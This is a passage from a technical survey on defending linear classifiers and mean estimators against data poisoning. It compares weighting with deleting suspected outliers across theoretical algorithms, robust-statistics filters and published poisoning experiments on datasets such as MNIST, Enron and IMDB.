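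The constant in "of order ε" may be extremely small. *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen and Zhang, 2021) gives explicit settings for a version of the algorithm. The proof allows at most a κ²/16 share of the points in the band to be corrupted, where κ is at most e^(−8π/c) and c measures how fast log-concave tails fall. For c = 1, κ²/16 is at most about 10⁻²³. These settings keep the proof simple, and an implementation need not use them, but the theorem guarantees nothing at the noise rates found in practice.

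The proof also requires a fair share of the clean points to lie near the true hyperplane, because otherwise the bands would be nearly empty. Data with a large margin violate this condition. Awasthi and colleagues remark that such data are typically easier and might need separate treatment. Later work found that a single pass with similar weights is enough when the data have a margin and meet some further conditions.

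### Fewer examples and less time

The original analysis requires a sample size that grows with d³, and the ellipsoid method is slow. Three papers between 2021 and 2023 addressed these problems. All three still weight the points, though two first delete a few extreme ones.

Shen and Zhang consider the case where w* has at most s nonzero coefficients out of d, for example when only 10 of 10,000 features matter. They first delete every point with a coordinate above a logarithmic threshold, which very probably removes no clean point, and then compute soft weights. To benefit from sparsity, they need a variance condition that covers only directions that differ from u by a nearly sparse vector v. Finding the worst such direction is NP-hard, so they replace the matrix vvᵀ by any positive semidefinite matrix H with a bounded trace and a bounded sum of absolute entries. Standard solvers can then find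 the largest weighted average of xᵀHx in polynomial time by semidefinite programming. This value is at least as large as the variance in any permitted direction, so capping it also caps the variance.

Their algorithm tolerates noise of order ε and needs about s²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors in d. With s = 10 and d = 10,000, s² is 100, whereas the ordinary weighting step would need a sample proportional to d², or 100 million. Omitting the bound on the trace would make the weights easier to find but lower the tolerance to order ε/s. It was still unknown whether s² could be reduced to s.

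Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, handled the general case with essentially the same weighting algorithm and a better proof. The sample has to be large enough for the clean points to satisfy the variance condition. Awasthi and colleagues had checked this with a general bound for families of functions, which is loose here because (w·x)² can be of order d for a single point. Shen splits w·x into u·x, which is at most b because of the band, and (w − u)·x. The average square of the second part is at most r² times the top eigenvalue of the average of the matrices xxᵀ. A Chernoff-type inequality for sums of random matrices shows that about d points, up to logarithmic factors, keep this eigenvalue below a constant. The narrowest band contains a share of order ε of the data, so about d/ε examples are enough overall.

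The same paper extends the guarantee to a form of bounded contamination, in which some clean points are removed before the algorithm sees the data. The remaining clean points form a random sample only when combined with the removed ones, so Shen's proof compares the weighted loss with the loss on the combined set. However, the learner must be able to request a fresh batch of data in each of the log(1/ε) rounds. Shen left the usual single-batch model open.

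Running time was the remaining problem. Shen (2023), in *PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise in Nearly Linear Time*, estimates that the ellipsoid method makes the earlier algorithm take time of order md⁴ on m examples with d features, while reading the data takes time md. With 1,000 features, the algorithm takes a billion times longer than reading the data, ignoring logarithms.

Shen first considers a shortcut that relies on the data being Gaussian. The vector √(π/2)·yx has mean w* when (x, y) is clean, so a fast algorithm for estimating the mean of contaminated data can estimate w* directly. This takes time of order md, but it tolerates only a contamination rate of order ε/log(1/ε) and needs about d/ε² examples.

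The main algorithm keeps the rounds and the bands but speeds up the search for weights. It deletes excessively long points, which very probably removes no clean ones, and gives the rest equal weight. It then repeatedly reduces the weights until the top eigenvalue of the weighted sum of the matrices xxᵀ is at most 1,350 times a constant bound for clean data. Capping the variance in all directions is enough here because u·x is already small in the band and w − u is short. The algorithm uses the matrix multiplicative weights method to handle several high-variance directions at once, instead of finding one bad direction at a time. It scores each point by how far it extends along these directions, and a filter from robust statistics lowers the weights of points with high scores.

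The filter removes at least as much weight from the corrupted points as from the clean ones, so if the corrupted share is ξ, the total weight falls by at most 2ξ. This is slightly more than the original program allows but still small enough for the proof. A stochastic gradient method then minimises the weighted hinge loss to within a constant, which is accurate enough for each round.

| Method | Treatment of outliers | Noise tolerance | Sample size m | Running time |
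|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klivans, Long and Servedio, uniform distribution | deletes | ε²/log(d/ε) | d³/ε² | md³/log m |
| Awasthi and colleagues, with Shen's 2021 analysis | weights | ε | d/ε | md⁴ log(1/ε) |
| Shen and Zhang, s nonzero coefficients | deletes points with extreme coordinates, then weights | ε | s²/ε | polynomial |
| Shen, 2023 | deletes very long points, then weights | ε | d/ε | md log⁴(1/ε) |

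The entries omit constants, and the sample sizes and the last running time also omit some logarithmic factors. The last three rows hold for isotropic log-concave data.

### Certifying a single prediction

All these guarantees concern the average error over fresh clean points, but an attacker may care about only one point. For instance, a company might poison a recommendation engine's data so that it recommends a particular product. A classifier with 1% error can still be wrong about the point the attacker chose.

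Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, study learners that attach a guarantee to each prediction. For a point x, the learner outputs a label and a number η_x. The label must be correct whenever the true classifier belongs to the assumed class and the adversary has corrupted at most a share η_x of the training data, even if the adversary targeted x. This is stronger than a certificate that the prediction would not change under attack, since a classifier that labels everything −1 never changes its predictions but may be wrong.

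The best such learner is simple in principle. If the adversary corrupted at most a share η of the sample, the true classifier disagrees with at most a share η of the examples. So if all classifiers with that few disagreements give x the same label, that label is correct. To compute η_x, the learner finds the classifier with the fewest disagreements among those that label x as +1, and does the same for −1. It predicts the label given by whichever of the two has fewer disagreements. η_x is the other classifier's number of disagreements minus one, divided by the sample size.

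No learner with this guarantee can certify more, because the adversary can again make two classifiers indistinguishable. If the two classifiers give x different labels and disagree on a share 2η of the clean sample, the adversary only has to relabel half of the points where they disagree.

This search is NP-hard for halfspaces, so Balcan and colleagues instead assume isotropic log-concave data and malicious noise, and run a deterministic version of the weighting algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues. With high probability, its output has error of order η for every way the adversary could choose the examples it controls. For log-concave data, a small error means a small angle, so w* lies within an angle of order η of the learned direction. A tilt this small can change the label of x only if x is within a distance of about η‖x‖ of the learned hyperplane. All points farther away get a certificate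 from this geometric argument, so the weights are needed only to find the halfspace.

A typical point has length √d, so the learner certifies all but a share of about √d·η of the points, up to logarithmic factors. The uncertified share therefore grows with the dimension, although the average error does not depend on it. For the uniform distribution on a ball, with enough data, Balcan and colleagues calculate that the ideal learner can certify over 80% of points in nine dimensions when 1% of the data are corrupted. In 10,000 dimensions, the same formula gives no guarantee once the corrupted share exceeds about 0.16%. Their lower bound shows that the efficient learner's certified region is close to the largest possible. Each tilt by an angle of order η mislabels only a share of order η of the points, but different tilts mislabel different points, and high dimensions allow many directions of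 tilt.

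## Weights and deletion in the filters of robust statistics, 2016 to 2026

The filter that Shen used to speed up the search for weights comes from robust statistics, which studies estimates that stay accurate when part of the data is corrupted. Its central problem is estimating a mean, which is simpler than classification because there are no labels. An algorithm receives n points in d dimensions and must estimate the mean μ of their distribution under bounded contamination at rate η. In this setting, one can compare algorithms that weight points with algorithms that delete them almost line by line.

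The ordinary average is a poor estimate of the mean of contaminated data because one point placed far enough away can move it anywhere. The median of each coordinate resists distant points, but the small errors in each coordinate add up to a total error that grows with the dimension. The Tukey median, a point that lies deep inside the data in every direction, is accurate for Gaussian data in any dimension but NP-hard to compute. In 2016 Diakonikolas and co-authors, and independently Lai, Rao and Vempala, published the first polynomial-time algorithms whose error hardly depends on the dimension.

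### Stability

Any defence will also remove some clean data, so it can work only if that does little harm. The condition that guarantees this is stability. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, state it for clean data with variance 1 in every direction. The clean points are stable with radius δ if, for every choice of weights between 0 and 1 that average at least 1 − η,

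- the weighted mean lies within δ of μ, and
- the weighted average of (v·(x − μ))² lies within δ²/η of 1 for every direction v of length 1.

Deleting the largest 1% of a Gaussian sample along some direction moves the mean by about 0.027. Deleting the most extreme 1%, counting both tails, lowers the variance from 1 to about 0.92. In general, δ is of order η√log(1/η) for Gaussian and similarly light-tailed data.

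If the variance is only known to be bounded, δ is of order √η. For example, suppose 1% of the clean points lie at 10 and the rest at 0, so that the variance is about 1. Deleting that 1% removes all the variance and moves the mean by 0.1, which is √η for η = 0.01. Up to logarithmic factors, d/η² random points are enough for a light-tailed sample to be stable, and d/η are enough under bounded variance once a few extreme points are removed.

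The definition allows any weights, but the worst case is always a deletion. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, recall the standard fact that if n weights add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(n − k), they are an average of weightings that delete k points and treat the others equally. With three points and k = 1, for example, the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are 40% of (0.5, 0, 0.5) plus 60% of (0.5, 0.5, 0). The distance of the weighted mean from μ is a convex function of the weights, so an average of deletions cannot have a larger distance than the worst deletion in it. The same argument works for the variance. Weighting and deletion therefore do the same worst-case harm to the clean data, and they differ in how an algorithm finds the weights or the subset.

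Stability also gives the algorithm a stopping rule. If the remaining corrupted points have a share η of the weight and shift the mean by Δ along v, they lie on average Δ/η away and add about Δ²/η to the variance. So if the weighted variance is at most 1 + λ in every direction, the shift is at most about √(ηλ), and the total error is of order δ + √(ηλ). The algorithm can compute the weighted variance without knowing which points are corrupted.

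### Solving for the weights or filtering

Two families of algorithms look for weights that give the data small variance, and Oliveira and colleagues trace both to the 2016 paper of Diakonikolas and co-authors. One finds all the weights at once by solving an optimisation problem, much like the program of Awasthi, Balcan and Long. That program measures variance around the origin, so its conditions are linear in the weights. In mean estimation the variance is around the weighted mean, which moves when the weights change, and the problem is no longer convex. Algorithms in this family instead solve convex relaxations, often semidefinite programs, and can be slow. According to *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019), a fast version by Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge takes time of order nd/η⁶, and 1/η⁶ is a trillion when η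 = 1%.

The other family filters the data:

1. Give every point weight 1.
2. Compute the weighted mean and the direction v in which the weighted variance is largest.
3. If that variance is below a fixed multiple of the clean variance, output the weighted mean.
4. Otherwise give each point the score τ_i = (v·(x_i − m))², where m is the weighted mean. Reduce the weights of high-scoring points or delete some of them, and return to step 2.

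The weighted sum of the scores is proportional to the variance along v. Clean points contribute roughly their normal variance, so if the variance is ten times normal, corrupted points account for about nine tenths of the sum.

### Three update rules

Let τ_max be the largest score. The fourth step can use any of these rules:

- **Soft rule:** multiply the weight of each point by 1 − τ_i/τ_max.
- **Independent deletion:** delete each point with probability τ_i/τ_max, with a separate random draw for each.
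- **Threshold:** delete every point whose score exceeds T. Either T is random, drawn uniformly between 0 and τ_max, or it is fixed in advance.

The soft rule removes w_iτ_i/τ_max of weight from point i, where w_i is the point's current weight. Let A be the sum of w_iτ_i over the clean points and B the same sum over the corrupted points. The rule then removes A/τ_max of clean weight and B/τ_max of corrupted weight. If the clean points account for less than half of the total score A + B, then A < B, so the rule removes more corrupted weight than clean weight.

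Dong and colleagues apply the soft rule t times with the same τ_max, which turns the weight of point i into w_i(1 − τ_i/τ_max)^t. They stop when the total score falls to a chosen level, which must be at least twice an upper bound on A. Until then the clean points account for less than half of the total score, because their score can only fall as their weights fall. The total score decreases with t, so a binary search finds the right t without running every round.

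The two random rules delete each point with the same probability. A threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and τ_max falls below τ_i with probability τ_i/τ_max, which is also the probability that independent deletion removes point i. If all weights are 1, both rules delete on average A/τ_max clean points and B/τ_max corrupted ones.

### Ten points

In this example, eight clean points have scores 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 5, and two corrupted points have scores 8 and 10. The clean points account for 12 of the total score of 30. One round of each rule gives the following results.

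| Rule | Clean points removed | Corrupted points removed | Chance of removing more clean than corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft rule | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Independent deletion | 1.2 on average | 1.8 on average | 13% |
| Random threshold | 1.2 on average | 1.8 on average | 20% |
| Fixed threshold at 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold at 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 100% |

Under the soft rule, the clean point with score 5 keeps half its weight, and the corrupted points keep 0.2 and 0. The total score is then 10, with 8.4 coming from the clean points. After a second round, the rule would have removed more weight in total from the clean points (2.04) than from the corrupted ones (1.96). The stopping condition prevents this. With an upper bound of 12 on the clean score, the algorithm stops as soon as the total score is at most 24, which happens after one round.

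When the random threshold falls below 2, it deletes at least three clean points along with the two corrupted ones. More data does not reduce this risk. If the sample contains 1,000 copies of each of the ten points, a random threshold still deletes more clean than corrupted points 20% of the time. Independent deletion removes about 1,200 clean points and 1,800 corrupted ones from the same sample. The difference of 600 is about 19 standard deviations, so it is practically impossible for independent deletion to remove more clean points than corrupted ones.

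### What randomness costs over many rounds

Under the soft rule, the clean points never lose more total weight than the corrupted points, which start with only a share η of the weight. The random rules need a further argument, because one unlucky round could delete many clean points and later rounds could delete more.

In an appendix, Dong and colleagues analyse a filter that deletes each point independently with probability τ_i/τ_max, recomputes τ_max among the survivors, and repeats until the total score is low enough. With high probability, it deletes at most ηn/s more clean points than corrupted ones. The user can raise the parameter s as long as the sample size is at least of order s/η, up to logarithmic factors. The full mean-estimation algorithm calls the filter a number of times that grows as a power of log(nd), and choosing s of that size keeps the total loss of clean points below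 2ηn, compared with ηn for the soft rule.

The error of the final estimate is of the same order under both rules, but the bounds for deletion are worse by logarithmic factors. Dong and colleagues know of no theoretical advantage of deletion for this problem. They include it because it is closer to earlier filters and to the outlier scores in their own experiments. They also note that one can read a point's weight in a random filter as the probability that the point has survived so far.

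Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA*, find the direction in which clean data vary most by deleting points whose scores exceed a random threshold. Each new threshold is uniform between 0 and the previous one, so the range of remaining scores halves on average. The filter deletes more corrupted than clean points only in expectation, but this means the excess of clean over corrupted deletions is not expected to grow. A martingale argument, which bounds how far that excess can rise by chance, shows that with high probability at least a fraction 1 − 3η of the clean points survives all the filters.

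Thresholds also save memory. The algorithm stores a direction and a cut-off for each filter instead of one weight per point, and recomputes which points survive. Soft weights allow the same saving, because a short formula gives the weight of any point from its scores. Both versions save memory only if they need few filters, and the number of filters depends on how the points are scored. If the adversary spreads its points over d perpendicular directions, a filter that scores points only along the direction of largest variance may need d rounds. Scoring along many high-variance directions at once, as in Shen's fast algorithm, reduces the number of rounds to order log² d in the analysis of Dong and colleagues.

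Variance-based scores can miss outliers that are easy to recognise one by one, because they detect points that together increase the variance of the data. Dong and colleagues tested their score on a data set of internet advertisements in which 10% of the points were such outliers. It ranked a random outlier above a random normal point 63% of the time, compared with 86% for a simple score based on the distance to neighbouring points.

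### What a fixed threshold needs

A fixed threshold uses no randomness, but it requires knowing how many clean points lie beyond it. Suppose a sample of 10,000 contains 100 clean points at distance 10 from the current mean along v, 50 corrupted points at distance 30, and 9,850 clean points at distance 0. The clean variance is about 1, and the corrupted points account for 82% of the total score. A threshold at distance 9 deletes all 50 corrupted points but also 100 clean ones. The soft rule removes the full weight of the corrupted points and only about 11 units of clean weight. The soft rule requires an upper bound on the clean variance, whereas the fixed threshold requires a bound on the clean tail.

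Such a bound exists for Gaussian data. On average, fewer than one in a million clean Gaussian points lies more than five standard deviations from the mean in a given direction, so a cut-off there deletes almost no clean points. The deletion algorithm of Klivans, Long and Servedio could also use a fixed cut-off, because the uniform distribution on the sphere has equally light tails.

Standard filters lose some accuracy even when the clean data are Gaussian. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* that these filters start removing points only when the variance exceeds 1 by a constant times η log(1/η). The most extreme fraction η of clean points have squared distances of order log(1/η), so a filter that started at a smaller excess might remove too many clean points. Corrupted points can therefore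 remain about √log(1/η) standard deviations away, and the error is of order η√log(1/η) instead of the optimal η. The 2024 algorithm reduces the error to order η by scoring points along about log(1/η) separate directions together, since a clean point is very unlikely to be extreme in all of them. It assumes a weaker contamination model, in which the adversary adds points but doesn't remove any.

### The landscape of the weights

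An algorithm can change weights gradually by following a gradient, which it cannot do with subsets. Let κ = k/n be the share of the n points that the weights may in effect delete, chosen slightly above the corrupted share. The algorithm minimises the largest variance of the weighted data in any direction, using weights that are at most 1/(n − k) and add up to 1. This problem is not convex, so a gradient method might get stuck before reaching the minimum. Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that any point where it can get stuck still gives an accurate estimate of the mean. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt then showed that such points are also close to the minimum if κ < 1/3, but can be arbitrarily far from it otherwise.

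Oliveira and colleagues explain the one-third limit with a function F that the algorithm cannot compute. F(w) is the largest amount, over all directions, by which the weighted variance around the true mean exceeds the true variance. It is convex, because the true mean does not move with the weights. Let w* be the weights that minimise F, and let D be the distance between the weighted means of w and w*. Ignoring small statistical errors, and assuming that the clean variance is the same in every direction, two inequalities hold:

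- F(w) − F(w*) ≥ ((1 − κ)/κ) · D²
- g·(w − w*) ≥ F(w) − F(w*) − 2D², where g is the vector of scores that the algorithm can compute.

The first inequality uses the earlier stopping argument that a small share of the weight can shift the mean only by adding a lot of variance. The 2D² in the second comes from using the weighted mean in place of the true one. Together they give g·(w − w*) ≥ ((1 − κ)/κ − 2) · D². If the right-hand side is positive, a small step against the scores moves the weights towards w*. The factor in front of D² is 7 at κ = 10%, about 0.33 at 30% and zero at exactly one third. Oliveira and colleagues found this threshold in numerical experiments with all four gradient methods they tested.

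One of the four methods is close to the soft rule. It multiplies each weight by 1 minus a multiple of the score, then rescales the weights and enforces the cap. In this method a point that lost weight early can regain it, whereas the weights in a filter can only fall.

All four methods need one top eigenvector per step, plus a projection that enforces the cap. If the clean variance is known or equal in every direction, they reach the optimal error up to constants, even when the heaviness of the tails is unknown. For a general unknown covariance, the error has an extra term of order √κ times the largest clean standard deviation. For three of the methods, the error from stopping after T steps falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. For a new method, it falls as T^(−1/2), but each step requires solving a quadratic program.

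### Turning weights into a subset

Some training software accepts only a list of examples, so one may want to turn weights into a subset. Suppose the weights q_i lie between 0 and 1, and keep each point independently with probability q_i. Measure the points from the weighted mean, and suppose that the sum of q_i(v·x_i)² is at most nV for every direction v. Along v, the sum of the kept points then has average zero and variance

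Σ q_i(1 − q_i)(v·x_i)² ≤ nV.

Summing this over d perpendicular directions and dividing by n² shows that the mean of the subset typically moves by at most about √(dV/n), if the weights remove only a small share of the total. For 1,000 dimensions, a million points and V = 2, this bound is 0.045, while the sampling error of the clean mean is about 0.032.

The subset's variance should also be small in every direction, which requires that no point be extremely long. If every squared length is at most L, the probability that the subset's variance exceeds 2V in some direction is at most d · 0.68^(nV/L), by a matrix version of the Chernoff bound. In the same example, if no point is more than five times as long as a typical clean one, then L = 25,000 and this probability is below one in a billion.

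If the points can be arbitrarily long, random rounding can undo the effect of the weights. In the earlier example on a line, ten corrupted points at distance 200 had weights of about 0.0025. Rounding deletes all ten with probability 97.5%, but any point it keeps returns to full weight and pulls with a force of 200 instead of 0.5. Five such points would outweigh the 990 clean points, but rounding almost never keeps that many in this example. A single point at distance 100,000 would be enough, however small its chance of being kept. Deleting very long points before computing the weights, as Dong and colleagues do, prevents this.

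Rounding therefore does little harm when n is much larger than d and the points have bounded length. The guarantee is no longer certain, accuracy falls slightly, and the required sample size grows by some constant and logarithmic factors.

### What does not carry over to classification

The proof for the soft rule uses only arithmetic on the scores, so it applies to any problem in which corrupted points hold most of the total score. But stability of the clean data's mean and variance does not guarantee a stable classifier. If ten clean examples in 1,000 fix the position of the hyperplane, removing them may barely change the mean and variance and still leave the best halfspace undetermined. A theorem about classifiers therefore needs a further assumption about the clean points near the boundary.

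A low score is also weaker evidence that a point is harmless when the data have labels. A corrupted point close to the centre does little harm to an estimate of the mean, but a few such points with false labels can change the majority label in a small region.

Rounding also becomes harder, because a classifier is not a weighted average of the examples. The examples that affect the slope of the hinge loss change with w. A rounded training set has to reproduce the loss for every candidate halfspace at once, whereas the calculation above covers one fixed sum. This is possible under some conditions. Awasthi and colleagues draw a small labelled subset from each band, which is a form of random rounding, but their proof relies on the band and on log-concave data.

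One can also use mean estimation directly, because each step of gradient descent uses the mean of the examples' gradients. In their streaming paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues do this for logistic regression, in which the probability of a positive label rises smoothly with w*·x. For Gaussian points and a vector w* of bounded length, their estimate of w* has an error of order √η. If w* is also not too short, the resulting halfspace disagrees with the best one on a share of points of order √η. At a noise rate η of 0.01%, that share is 1%, up to constants.

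## Weighting and deletion in experiments on linear classifiers, 2017 to 2026

The guarantees described so far assume idealised clean data, such as Gaussian points. Real images and texts may not fit these assumptions, so researchers have also measured how much an attacker can raise the error of a linear classifier trained on such data. Three studies from 2017 and 2018 measured this for defences that delete examples, but none included a defence that weights them.

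### Deleting points far from the centre of their class

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained support vector machines on four data sets. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features that a neural network computed. The other two consist of 4,137 e-mails from the company Enron, some of them spam, and 25,000 positive or negative reviews from the film site IMDB. The attacker could add examples but not remove clean ones. Percentages of added examples are relative to the clean data, so an attacker who adds 30% controls 23% of the final training set.

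The defence computes the average point, or centroid, of each class. It deletes every example that lies too far from the centroid of its labelled class, either in ordinary distance or along the line between the two centroids. Such a rule limits the damage from every possible attack, including those that nobody has tried. Let ŵ be the classifier that training produces, w any other classifier, and ε the share of added examples. Because ŵ minimises the total loss and no loss is negative,

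average clean loss of ŵ ≤ average clean loss of w + ε · (largest loss of w on any point the defence lets through).

The right-hand side does not depend on the attack, so one can search for the w that minimizes it. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the same number also bounds the error. The bound is approximate because it assumes that ŵ does about as well on fresh data as on the training data and that the defence deletes few important clean examples.

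In the first experiments, the defender knew the true centroids. With 30% added examples, no attack raised the test error above 4% on MNIST-1-7 or Dogfish, where the certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB, adding only 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words, which give the attacker more features to exploit but don't help separate the classes.

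In practice, a defender has to estimate the centroids from the contaminated data. At 30% contamination, the attacker could move the centroids and so change which points the defence deleted, which raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. Both data sets remained certifiably safe at 5% contamination or less.

### Attacks designed to pass the detectors

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways of finding suspicious examples. Two used the distances to the centroids described above. Of the other three, one looked for examples with a high loss under a first classifier, one for examples far from their nearest neighbours, and one for examples outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data. Each detector deleted the most suspicious 5% of each class, while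 the attacker added at most 3%. On Enron, the attacker added about 124 examples and a detector deleted about 213, so a perfect detector could have removed them all.

The attacks raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24% and on IMDB from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five detectors the defender used. The error on Dogfish rose from 1% to 8%, and the error on MNIST-1-7 hardly changed. Broadly, the attacks worked because corrupted examples that resemble each other pass a detector that compares neighbours, and because the attacker can keep each one within the limits of the other detectors. The corrupted examples need not have a high loss, since the classifier may learn to fit them.

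Older attacks that ignored defences failed against the same detectors, so a defence tested only against those attacks may look much safer than it is. The test also favoured the attacker, who knew the test set and the training procedure in advance. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization, which limits the effect of any single example, can increase the damage because the classifier is less able to fit the few corrupted examples, which then continue to influence it.

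### Sever

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) looks for corrupted examples by their joint effect on training. The algorithm trains a classifier and computes the gradient of each example's loss, which determines how that example changes w during training. It then applies the filter from mean estimation to these gradients instead of to the points, and retrains on the remaining examples. The theory uses a random threshold, but the experiments deleted a fixed share of the examples in each of two rounds.

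The attacks were generated with the method of Koh and colleagues, using many settings. On Enron with 1% of examples corrupted, Sever's worst error across all the attacks was 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other defences. On synthetic Gaussian data with 500 features, the clean error was 5.8%. With 1.5% of examples corrupted, deleting high-loss examples gave an error above 30% under the attack that hurt that defence most. Sever's error stayed at or below 9.05% under the attacks that hurt it most, with up to 3% of examples corrupted.

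When 3% of the Enron examples were corrupted, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%, though its error was still at most 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks. In the other six, some corrupted examples remained after the first round because the classifier labelled them correctly with a margin greater than 1, so their hinge loss had no gradient. After Sever deleted other corrupted examples, the new classifier mislabelled the remaining ones and their scores became large. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks.

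| Data | Deletion rule | Added share | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | true centroids | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| MNIST-1-7 | estimated centroids | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | estimated centroids | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| Dogfish | any of five detectors | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| IMDB | any of five detectors | 3% | 12% | 29% |
| Enron | any of five detectors | 3% | 3% | 24% |
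| Enron | Sever, two rounds | 3% | 3% | 13.5% |
| Enron | Sever, two rounds | 1% | 3% | 7.3% |

The rows for Sever show results under the most damaging of the attacks tried. These attacks were not designed to defeat Sever, so an attacker who targeted it might do more damage.

Deletion also removes clean examples. To allow for unequal class sizes, Sever deleted about 3.3% of the Enron examples when 1% were corrupted, so at least two of every three deleted examples were clean. *SAGE* (2026) reports deletion counts for image classification on CIFAR-10, with 500 corrupted images among 50,000. Its own method, which starts from verified examples, deleted between 769 and 995 images, including more than 480 of the corrupted ones. A competing method, Meta-Sift, deleted 1,000 images, of which at most 105 were corrupted.

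### Why a small weight can stop helping

Giving suspected examples a small weight instead of deleting them could preserve part of the influence of clean examples suspected by mistake. But whether a small weight makes a corrupted example harmless depends on the training method.

The loss of logistic regression on an example is ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)). If some halfspace labels every training example correctly, the data are separable, and lengthening w in the direction that defines this halfspace brings the loss ever closer to zero. Gradient descent therefore increases the length of w without limit, but only the direction of w affects the predictions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the halfspace whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training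 example. This halfspace depends only on the positions of the nearest examples.

Positive weights don't change the limiting direction of w. When y w·x is large, the weighted loss is about q·exp(−y w·x), which equals exp(−(y w·x + ln(1/q))). A weight of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as adding 4.6 to y w·x, an addition that becomes negligible as y w·x grows with w. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that the limit is the same for any weights between two positive constants. The distance to the limiting direction shrinks like 1/log t after t steps, and the weights affect only the constant in front. A weight of zero is different because it removes the example from the loss.

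A single corrupted example can make a halfspace that fits all its training data mislabel clean points. Suppose the true direction is (1, 0) and the clean examples are (1, −1) with label +1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. The adversary adds (−1, 2) with the false label +1. The maximum-margin halfspace through the origin then has direction (3, 2), which is 34 degrees from the true direction. It fits all three examples but mislabels a new clean point at (1, −2). Every halfspace through the origin that fits the corrupted example makes the same error, because (1, −2) is the negative of (−1, 2).

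Suppose the corrupted example has weight 0.01, and gradient descent starts at zero with steps of size 1. After 100 steps, the tilt is about 10 degrees and the classifier still labels the fresh point correctly. After roughly 1,200 steps, it fits the corrupted example and mislabels the fresh point. After 200,000 steps, the tilt is about 32 degrees. A smaller weight delays the failure by a factor somewhat larger than the reduction in weight, but does not prevent it. Deleting the corrupted example keeps the direction at (1, 0) however long training lasts.

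Deletion works only if it is complete. If the adversary adds 1,000 copies of (−1, 2) and the defender deletes 999, training converges to the same limit as it would with all 1,000.

### What a bound on the length of w changes

Suppose we now minimise the weighted hinge loss on the same three examples, with the length of w at most 1. Shen uses this kind of bound, limiting the length to 1/γ, where γ is the clean margin, which is 1 here. If all the weights are 1, the minimiser is (0.6, 0.8), which mislabels the clean example at (1, −1). If the corrupted example has a weight below 1/2, the minimiser is exactly (1, 0).

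At w = (1, 0), both clean examples have y w·x = 1, just enough for a loss of zero. Tilting w towards the corrupted example by a small angle θ raises the loss of the clean example at (1, −1) by about θ and lowers the corrupted example's loss by about 2θ. With weight q on the corrupted example, the tilt lowers the total loss only if 2q is more than 1. More training does not change this comparison, because w cannot grow. In logistic regression without a bound, the force from the clean examples shrinks exponentially as w grows, until even an opposing force of 0.01 is enough to turn w.

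The weights affect the minimum only if the bound on the length of w is tight enough. If w may have length 3.7, it can reach (3, 2), where the hinge loss is zero on all three examples, so the weights make no difference. The support vector machines in the poisoning experiments penalized the squared length of w, which also keeps w from growing and so preserves the effect of the weights.

Many real data sets have more features than examples. Enron has 5,116 features for 4,137 e-mails, and IMDB has 89,527 for 25,000 reviews. A halfspace can usually fit any labels on such data, including false ones. When there are many more examples than features, false labels usually make the data impossible to separate. Xu and colleagues showed that the example weights then have a lasting effect, because w settles at a finite value that depends on the weights in the directions where the examples conflict. If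 the examples conflict in only some directions, w still grows in the others.

### Experiments that compare weights with removal

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed that the effect of weighting fades during training before Xu and colleagues proved it. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network on two separable classes of 512 points each in the plane. Whatever the class weights, the boundaries approached similar positions as training went on. They also trained larger neural networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the share of images that the networks labelled as dogs. Flipping 5% of the labels did not restore the effect of the weights, because the networks could fit the false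 labels too.

Removing part of one class, by contrast, clearly changed the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change. Penalizing the squared length of the parameters restored some of the effect of the weights, both in logistic regression and in the networks. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments and found that the penalty helped only when the training classes were of equal size.

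These experiments compare weighting with removal, but they treat all examples in a class alike and contain no adversary. They show that the effect of weights can fade in practice, and do not measure how much error a weighting defence would allow under the attacks on Enron or IMDB. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study an adversary in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, but they measure the strength of the attack instead of comparing defences. They estimate how many training labels the adversary must change to alter the prediction for one chosen point. Finding the exact number is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so their method computes lower and upper bounds.

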